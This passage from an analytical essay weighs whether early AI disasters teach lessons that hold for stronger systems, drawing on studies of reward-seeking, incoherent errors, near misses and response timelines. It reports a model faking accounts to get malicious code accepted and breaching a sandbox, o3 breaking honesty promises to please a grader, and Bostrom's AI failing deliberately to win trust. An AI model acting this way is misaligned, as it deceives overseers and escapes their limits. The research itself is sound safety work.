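Researchers can also measure how failures change as models improve. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that simulated agents with a flawed reward sometimes changed their behaviour abruptly beyond a certain level of capability. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, larger networks learned to keep other cars from joining the motorway. Smaller networks showed little sign of this, so a lesson drawn from them would not have held for the larger ones. But the agents were tiny, and language models may change differently.

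Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a ventilator should deliver 20 breaths a minute. A controller that always sets 23 has a squared error of 9. All of that error is bias, so its incoherence is 0. A controller that sets 17 half the time and 23 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average setting is correct, so all of its error is variance and its incoherence is 1.

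The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every attempt.

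The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. Their errors tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs may sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If so, much of what people learned from the hospital accident would still be useful. Independent alarms and manual controls help against unpredictable errors from any system. The researchers also found that combining several answers made errors more consistent.

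However, the study's measure compares attempts with one another, so it can't show whether the actions within one attempt served a purpose. Mythos 5 overstepped in only a minority of the AISI test runs, which this measure would treat largely as inconsistency, yet its fake accounts clearly served to get its malicious code accepted. The models in the study are also well behind today's frontier.

### How training can spread a bad habit

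Training can make a model's failures more systematic. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. The second strategy, called reward-seeking, produces the same behaviour as the first whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

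Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, illustrates the difference with a game-playing AI whose boat spins in circles. The AI is reward-hacking, but it has no concept of a reward. A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects a grader to catch it is reward-seeking without hacking. Developers can stop the boat from spinning by changing how the game awards points, but if a reward-seeking model cheats on a test, fixing that test doesn't change its general strategy.

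Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell reward-seeking from good behaviour. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of fake documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 this way, both from a training run that included no safety training.

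| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the later stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 programming evaluations, its tendency to side with the grader rose on average, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Explicitly training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

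These results give reason for caution about the usual response to an AI incident, which is to train the model against whatever it did. Højmark and colleagues point out that this training may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in that setting. The fix might then fail where there is no grader or the grader makes mistakes.

The effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. In the original study, the trend also varied in strength between evaluations.

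A habit can spread in training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance cov(w, z), where z is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's probability. If attempts with the trait tend to score better, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common.

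For example, suppose a model speculates about its grader in 20 of every 100 attempts. Of those 20, 14 pass, as do 40 of the other 80. If the model learns to reproduce only the 54 passing attempts, it will speculate about its grader in 14 of every 54 attempts, or 26 percent. If the pass rates stay the same, that share reaches 57 percent after five rounds of this training. An investigator who examined the model at the start might reasonably have called the habit a minor quirk. When Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on language models in training, its estimates closely tracked the real changes.

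Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of misaligned ones. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare.

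Good habits can spread too. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a model's reinforcement learning. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it did better on dozens of separate evaluations of problems such as deception and reward-hacking. Finding out which part of training encouraged the misbehaviour in an early incident might therefore teach investigators more about stronger systems than describing the misbehaviour itself.

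### Which failures carry over

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have so far encountered only the easy versions of misalignment. The misaligned models they caught wrote down their bad reasoning, and researchers could provoke the misbehaviour with invented scenarios.

He expects greater capability to change what a misaligned model is like. A language model can play many characters, and training favours those that score well. A weak model scores better playing a limited AI, perhaps a fictional villain that resorts to blackmail, than playing a superintelligence, which it does badly. As the model improves, training may start to favour the superintelligence character, which could also be misaligned and much better at hiding it. Methods for catching the blackmailer might then fail to catch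 it.

Hubinger worries most about training AIs to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, for instance by running a company. Such training directly rewards gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 percent. In late 2025 he thought developers had not yet done much such training. An incident in a system without it may reveal little about systems that have had a lot of it.

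The ratings below are rough judgements, and they cover technical lessons only.

| Failure in a weak system | What people could learn | Likely transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor, no manual backup | Install independent alarms and manual controls | High, while people can still run the service themselves |
| Inconsistent errors on long tasks | Repeat the task and compare the results | Fairly high |
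| Misuse after someone bypasses a safeguard | Restrict access and patch faster | Medium, because each particular bypass goes out of date |
| Cheating on a badly designed test | Repair the test | Low for the repair, higher for the training pressure behind the cheating |
| Misaligned aims in a model's written reasoning | Monitor that reasoning | Low once models can hide their aims |
| Failed takeover by one AI | Contain an escaped AI | Medium for similar systems, low for many AIs at once or a far stronger one |

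On these ratings, the failures that seem most likely to cause an early disaster also provide the lessons that best hold for stronger systems. But those lessons are mostly about equipment and procedures, and they don't show whether a stronger system would have the aims its developers intended.

### Misalignment made in the laboratory

Researchers can study some kinds of misalignment without waiting for a disaster. They give a model a known flaw, then check whether their methods can find or remove it. They call these models "model organisms", after species such as fruit flies that biologists study. Hubinger values them because researchers know what is wrong with the model and can tell whether a method has worked. He wants to use them to study long-term goals before such goals appear in ordinary models. Researchers can also build them from recent models, whereas a disaster may involve an obsolete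 one.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used models with hidden behaviours to train an automated investigator. Their first two scoring methods failed because the investigator learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added some models with no hidden behaviour to teach the investigator not to raise false alarms. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. The trained investigator also generalised to harder cases, in which researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model instead of writing it into its instructions.

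This may still fail against a model that conceals its aims well. Rosu and Wang note that in an earlier benchmark, the auditing systems developers use largely failed against models that researchers had hardened to resist them. Researchers can also plant only the flaws they have thought of, and a real accident may reveal others.

Laboratory examples have been less persuasive outside the field. Hubinger considers them critical for convincing the world that the hard problems are real. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, people were mostly indifferent when AIs tried to escape or blackmail their operators in experiments, partly because the scenarios were contrived. The deaths of 3,000 hospital patients would be much harder to dismiss as contrived, even if researchers learned less about misalignment from the faulty sensor that caused them than from the experiments.

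## How contained incidents breed complacency

After an accident like the hospital failure, a good repair can leave people more confident in AI than before, even if nobody has learned anything about the stronger systems that come later. If the accident happens early, that confidence can grow for years before those systems arrive.

### Smarter and safer, up to a point

Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn comes at the end of a story about ordinary accidents. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement. Some people call for tighter oversight, and others for smarter systems with more common sense. The smarter systems work, so cars crash less often and military robots cause less collateral damage.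 People conclude from years of data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

Researchers then develop a much more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Its behaviour inspires more confidence as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to explain why the pessimists have been wrong so often, and a large industry wants the project to go ahead. The researchers release the AI, and it turns against people. Greater intelligence had made AI safer by reducing its mistakes, but above some level it helps an AI with the wrong aims achieve them.

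Such an AI may form its plan only once it is capable enough. Bostrom imagines one whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by answering questions well, being pleasant and earning money, and it gets better at all three as it becomes more intelligent. Eventually it realises that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Researchers who searched earlier versions for a hidden plan would have found nothing, because the plan did not exist yet.

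Bostrom also considers an AI that fails on purpose. If it expects its developers to give the next system similar aims, it might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it believe they have learned something and trust its successor more. This would take a great deal of foresight, so it is more a reason to suspect late incidents than early ones.

Some AI systems already have good or improving safety records. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened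 sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent.

These improvements are real, but self-driving cars can become safer without anyone learning what a more general AI would do with power, so the crash record has little bearing on the second half of Bostrom's story. The sandbox result is more relevant because it measures whether a model respects limits. However, it comes from a test, and Mythos 5.2 often considers that it might be being tested.

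### What a falling accident rate can rule out

Suppose the accident rate halves with each of three new generations of AI. The table shows one person's confidence in three views about how intelligence affects safety, before and after seeing this record. The middle column shows the probability of such a fall under each view.

| View | Before | Probability of the observed fall | After |
|---|---|---|---|
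| Smarter is always safer | 60% | 50% | 79% |
| Smarter is safer until a turning point | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| Smarter is more dangerous from the start | 25% | 1% | 1% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the first two figures in its row, divided by the sum of the three products. The record nearly eliminates the view that smarter systems are more dangerous from the start. It was equally likely under the other two views, so the odds between them stay at four to one. Confidence in a turning point rises from 15 to 20 percent. The person has good reason to worry less overall, since the two alarming views together have fallen from 40 percent to about 21. But the person would be wrong to treat all pessimists as one camp and conclude that the accident record had refuted them all.

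More good years provide only a little reassurance. Suppose twelve steps of improvement remain, with a 20 percent chance that a turning point comes at one of them, and that it is equally likely to come at any of the twelve. If the next four steps go well, the chance that a turning point still lies ahead falls to about 14 percent. But the chance that it comes at the very next step rises slightly, from 1.7 to 1.8 percent, because fewer steps remain at which it could come.

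Bostrom's story includes no early incident caused by misalignment. Such an incident would show people an AI that had bad aims and lacked only the ability to achieve them. If titotal is right that overconfident AIs will attack too soon, one of them would probably break the reassuring trend before a competent AI could exploit it. An accident caused by a bad sensor wouldn't break the trend, and fixing the sensor would add another data point to it.

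Better systems can also make people worse at catching the errors that remain. The Arbital article *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* illustrates this with a robotic car. If the car makes 99 percent of its decisions correctly, the driver has to grab the wheel every day and stays alert. At 99.99 percent, the driver has to intervene on only one day in a hundred, stops paying attention and eventually crashes. If the alert driver misses one error in a thousand and the bored driver misses half, the alert driver crashes about once in 1,000 days and the bored driver about once in 200, even though the bored driver's car makes a hundredth as many mistakes. Hospital staff who hadn't worked a ventilator by hand for five years would be much like the bored driver.

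### Near misses that feel like successes

People also tend to feel safer after a lucky escape. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure, depending on the version they read. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. The same probability of failure felt less threatening to them, even if they hadn't lowered their estimate of it.

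The pattern also appeared in experiments about hurricanes. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people who had information about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, even if they had a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. A second experiment, on evacuation, varied the stated probability of damage, and the near miss still had a strong effect. If officials react to AI incidents in the same way, better probability estimates may not be enough to make them cautious.

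Whether a contained incident breeds complacency depends largely on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. This held for decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. In an experiment by Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, a harmless near miss made people more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves, but one with obvious bad consequences didn't have this effect.

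After the hospital near miss, the managers could truthfully announce either that their safeguards had worked or that 3,000 people would have died if the technician who shut the system off had been on a break. The company that sold the controller would clearly prefer the first statement.

Personality also affects how people respond to near misses. *Take a risk or proceed with caution* (2020) reports three studies in which people strongly focused on preventing losses perceived greater risk in a near miss. A cautious regulator might therefore react differently from an ambitious founder.

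The hurricane experiments used imagined storms, and people may behave more sensibly in real ones. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after some residents had evacuated. When Fran approached later that year, the wasted trip played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to leave.

Evidence from airlines suggests that organisations learn from some near misses and overlook others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that between 1990 and 2007, US airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* adds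 that airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before.

The same article gives an example of a risk that people had come to accept. In March 2000, the pilots of a Southwest Airlines flight made a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The manoeuvre had worked before, but this time the aircraft went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

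Few of the AI failures that most worry researchers are of a kind known to have killed people. When Mythos 5 created fake accounts to get malicious code accepted, nobody could point to earlier deaths from the same cause. The airline findings suggest that developers will learn less from such events than they should. They also suggest that an early disaster caused by misalignment could help. Once a kind of failure had killed several hundred people, engineers would have a category for it and would find later near misses of that kind harder to ignore.

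### Getting used to a known fault

Repetition can make a fault seem less serious. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept what they would once have treated as a violation of their own standards. Her *System Effects* compares the losses of two NASA space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, were eroding in flight, and before the Columbia accident that foam was breaking off and hitting the shuttle. Both problems had a long history, and the shuttles had kept returning safely.

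Each time a shuttle returned, the next launch became easier to justify. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They thought the most unusual cases were unlikely to happen again. When damage appeared on flight after flight, they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as they had predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one repair, in which engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal. It was 36°F on the morning of the Challenger launch, and the booster manufacturer's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F. Managers overruled them, partly because the engineers didn't have enough data to prove the danger.

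NASA grounded the shuttle when other faults, including a cracked fuel duct, clearly threatened to destroy it, so it wasn't simply reckless in flying with the O-ring and foam problems. Nobody hid those problems, and people throughout the agency knew about them. But senior officials depended on the project engineers for their information, so every review started from the judgement that the previous flights had been acceptable. AI developers could follow a similar path if they train a model until some misbehaviour is rare, release it and see few complaints. Each release that goes well would make the remaining misbehaviour look more normal.

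The independent writer Gwern Branwen thinks this has already happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney. In 2023, Sydney threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so people found the threats funny and made songs and memes about them. Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, writes that Mikhail Parakhin, then a senior Microsoft executive, treated the behaviour as an easily patched bug. After enough patches, users came to see the behaviour as just the way Sydney was.

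Gwern argues that early failures will usually be clumsy, even endearing, attempts by an AI too weak to deceive anyone. People laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because they know that nearly all children grow into decent adults, but they have no such experience with AI. Some researchers expect weak models to try and fail many times before any is dangerous, as in titotal's simulation. Gwern replies that people won't recognise those attempts as warnings, because a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation."

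Patching Bing didn't keep Sydney out of other companies' models. Gwern reports that people found a striking version of the character in a Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024, probably because its training text included the original conversations. This is limited evidence of danger, because a model can imitate Sydney without sharing whatever caused the original behaviour.

Gwern's argument applies mainly to failures that hurt nobody, and he says that an event with victims is a disaster rather than a warning shot. People would not joke about 3,000 dead patients. But they could see the hospital disaster as a serious failure of medical equipment and still find it reassuring about extinction, because AI had gone badly wrong and the country had recovered within weeks. For people judging existential risk, a contained disaster can look much like the hurricane that passed by.

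### Warnings that nothing follows

Public warnings can also become less effective after repeated false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. Earlier warnings saved lives, but this effect was about as large as that of false alarms, so forecasters who caught more tornadoes by issuing more false alarms would have done little to reduce casualties.

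Other researchers doubt that false alarms make people complacent. On average, 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, whose answers gave less cause for concern. These answers may be compatible with the findings from casualty figures, since people who take warnings seriously in a survey may still be slower to reach shelter after several false alarms. Casualty figures would reflect that delay, but survey answers might not.

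An early AI disaster leaves plenty of time for this problem to develop. Suppose that leading researchers respond to the hospital deaths by warning of a 30 percent chance that AI will cause something far worse within five years. Even if that estimate is right, there is a 70 percent chance that nothing far worse will happen in that time. Many people would then remember the warning as a false alarm, as some did after the 2009 influenza pandemic proved milder than officials had feared. People would be less likely to listen to a second warning, even if AI had become much more capable by then.

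### Whether failures teach more than successes

Much of this evidence concerns near misses, and organisations may learn more from an actual disaster. Madsen and Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), found that organisations that launch rockets, satellites and shuttles learned more from failures than from successes. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that knowledge gained from failures also lasted longer, often for years. Desai gives the example of a piece of insulation that broke off the shuttle Atlantis in flight and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the incident. After insulation broke off Columbia and the crew of seven died, NASA suspended flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes.

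The statistical part of this finding is open to doubt. Madsen and Desai tested whether an organisation's next launch was more likely to succeed as its past failures accumulated, controlling for its past successes. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies the standard version of this method to random data, in which no learning could have taken place. Each simulated record had 1,000 events, each with a 1 percent chance of failure. The method should have found a significant effect by chance about 5 percent of the time, but it found one roughly half the time.

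To see why, we can divide a random launch record into stretches that each end with a failure. Within any stretch, every launch succeeds except the last, so failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. After the failure, a new stretch begins and the next launches mostly succeed. An analyst could easily conclude that the organisation had learned from its failure, although nothing had changed. With a corrected method, the paper finds no direct evidence of learning from failure in liver transplant surgery. It doesn't reanalyse the rocket data, so Madsen and Desai may still be right about launches.

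Blame is one reason organisations might not learn from failures. The paper cites Edmondson, a researcher who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5 percent, but said that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. Employees who expect punishment may not report problems. After a deadly AI disaster, with lawsuits in progress and politicians looking for culprits, developers might become more careful but less willing to disclose their near misses.

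### How fast concern fades

Even people who draw the right lesson may not act on it for long. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) studied US flood insurance purchases after large regional floods. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9 percent and then steadily declined. After nine years, the flood's effect was no longer distinguishable from zero.

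Gallagher found that a model in which homeowners gave more weight to recent floods fitted the pattern much better than one in which they used the full record, which couldn't reproduce the sudden rise and fall. New information doesn't explain the pattern very well. Most communities had decades of flood records and detailed maps, so another flood should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Price doesn't explain it either, because the government sets the rates and charges almost the same before and after a flood.

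The homeowners may have forgotten the flood, or they may have sold their houses to people who had never seen it. Insurance coverage fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. The same could happen in a fast-growing AI industry. Several years after an early disaster, many of the engineers and managers making decisions might never have dealt with it.

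Flood insurance also rose in communities that had escaped a flood but shared a television market with flooded ones. The increase was a third as large as in the flooded communities and lasted six years. It was no smaller when the flooded community had a very different flood history, so these homeowners were evidently reacting more to the news coverage than to what the flood implied about their own risk. News of a hospital accident could similarly make people worry about AI in general, including kinds of AI the accident provided no evidence about.

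A second flood produced another rise and another decline, so repeated AI disasters might keep concern alive. Repeated faults at NASA had the opposite effect, probably because the shuttle kept landing safely, whereas each flood did visible damage. Repeated AI failures might therefore keep people alert if they are deadly, but only get people used to AI failures if they are merely embarrassing.

A late disaster has many drawbacks, but people would have less time to forget it before transformative AI arrives. Suppose that concern about AI fades at a constant rate after a disaster and disappears after nine years. If the hospital disaster comes ten years before transformative AI, none is left when people need it most. If it comes two years before, 78 percent is left, and if it comes two months before, 98 percent is left.

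Governments can partly overcome this by acting while people are still alarmed. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewed insurance would keep coverage at the high level it reaches just after a flood. The equivalent for AI would be a law or an inspection agency that kept operating after public interest faded. It would also need protection from later neglect. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to create a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. According to Vaughan, NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Other reforms took effect, but budget decisions by the White House and Congress helped erode them in the 17 years between Challenger and the loss of Columbia.

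### Understanding the risk beforehand

Holly Elmore thinks people's reaction to a disaster depends largely on what they understood before it. She imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital reports a power failure and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have made up their minds or lost interest. Some who accept the finding debate whether doctors should have kept the patients alive. When a similar disaster happens, people worry less because they have heard of one before.

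She herself became alarmed because of ChatGPT, which hadn't hurt anyone. She knew enough about linguistics to have firm expectations about what a computer would need before it could hold a conversation. When ChatGPT held one without those things, she concluded that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime. She left her job and within months founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. Someone without those expectations might have seen only an impressive chatbot.

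Research on near misses partly supports Elmore. People became more cautious when they understood that a disaster had almost happened, and airlines learned from incidents they could connect to a known danger. But general expertise wasn't enough. NASA staff rated the lucky manager highly, and people with a special interest in natural disasters were also less likely to buy insurance after a near miss. Elmore wants to teach the public a general picture of why AI is dangerous, because people tend to mistake specific scenarios for predictions. The airline findings suggest that specific categories are useful too, at least for engineers and regulators who have to decide whether to investigate an odd event.

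Prior beliefs can also mislead. Someone who expects misalignment may blame it on television for a disaster that engineers are still investigating. If the engineers then trace the deaths to a broken pressure sensor, the public will remember another false alarm. An early disaster would leave time to correct such mistakes and explain what the failure did and did not imply about stronger systems. If the disaster came two months before transformative AI, officials would have to rely on the understanding they already had.

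## How much time a late incident leaves

In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith argues that, other things equal, early warning shots are better than late ones, because weaker systems are easier to control and people have more time to respond. The value of this extra time depends on how long a response takes and how far AI advances in the meantime.

### From the first deaths to a working rule

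After a disaster, somebody has to notice it, establish that AI caused it and find out why. Officials then have to choose a remedy, legislators have to pass it and an agency has to enforce it. In the hospital case, staff would notice within minutes. Attributing the deaths to the AI controller might take days if its logs survived, or months if the hospitals first suspected a power failure and the manufacturer's lawyers withheld the logs.

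Some laws already set deadlines for reporting incidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But these periods start only when the company learns of the incident, and the company can meet the deadline without knowing what went wrong.

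New rules take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them began a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

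California was quicker. A state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in late September, and it took effect in January 2026. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator a year earlier, so the whole effort took almost two years.

Legislators can move much faster in an emergency. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Senate had passed it by 98 votes to 1. It was quick partly because officials already had a list of powers they wanted, and partly because Congress didn't wait for the investigation into the attacks, which took until July 2004. Congress had set several of the new powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made most of them permanent. A hasty AI law could also outlast the emergency, and if transformative AI were near, there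 might not be time to correct it.

The table gives two invented schedules for the hospital disaster. A law passes as quickly as the Patriot Act did in the fast schedule and takes as long as SB 53 did in the slow one.

| Step | Fast response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Minutes | Minutes |
| Establish that AI caused it | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Find out why | 6 weeks | 7 months |
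| Choose a remedy | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Pass a law | 6 weeks | 9 months |
| Start enforcing it | 2 months | 3 months |
| Total | About 6 months | 24 months |

If the disaster came two months before transformative AI, then even on the fast schedule, engineers would only just have finished their diagnosis when transformative AI arrived. Some steps could overlap, as they did in 2001, but lawmakers would then risk passing a law that addresses the wrong fault.

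Governments can also use powers they already have. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recalls that in June the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. So officials can interrupt the sale of a frontier model much faster than legislators can pass a law. But taking a model off the market doesn't by itself stop its developer from using it internally to build the next one.

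### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks progress by their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled roughly every seven months. The latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

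The table assumes that the best AI at the time of the disaster can do tasks that take a person two working days. It shows how much AI would improve during each response.

| Length of response | If the horizon doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 doublings, to under 4 working days | 1.7 doublings, to just over 6 working days |
| 24 months | 3.4 doublings, to about 22 working days | 6.7 doublings, to about 200 working days |

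With a fast response, the new rules would take effect while AI systems still resemble the one that failed. If the response is slow and AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the rules would apply to systems that can take on tasks about a hundred times as long. Reporting rules might still work then, but a rule that relied on a person checking each piece of the AI's work probably wouldn't.

The doubling time seems to describe METR's test results fairly reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable, because one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would move the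 date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

It's less clear that the tests reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were constant, real work would trail the tests by about a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the horizon for real work must be doubling more slowly than the horizon in tests. Officials might then have more time than the table suggests.

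Progress in pretraining also accelerated sharply this year. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall as much during a six-month response as it previously did in three and a half years, and as much during a 24-month response as it previously did in 14 years.

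This rate may not last. Commenting on the analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, much of the sudden fall would be due to OpenAI catching up. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is definitely true.

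A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two broader capability indices, ECI and MCI, show no such break. To explain the gap, METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

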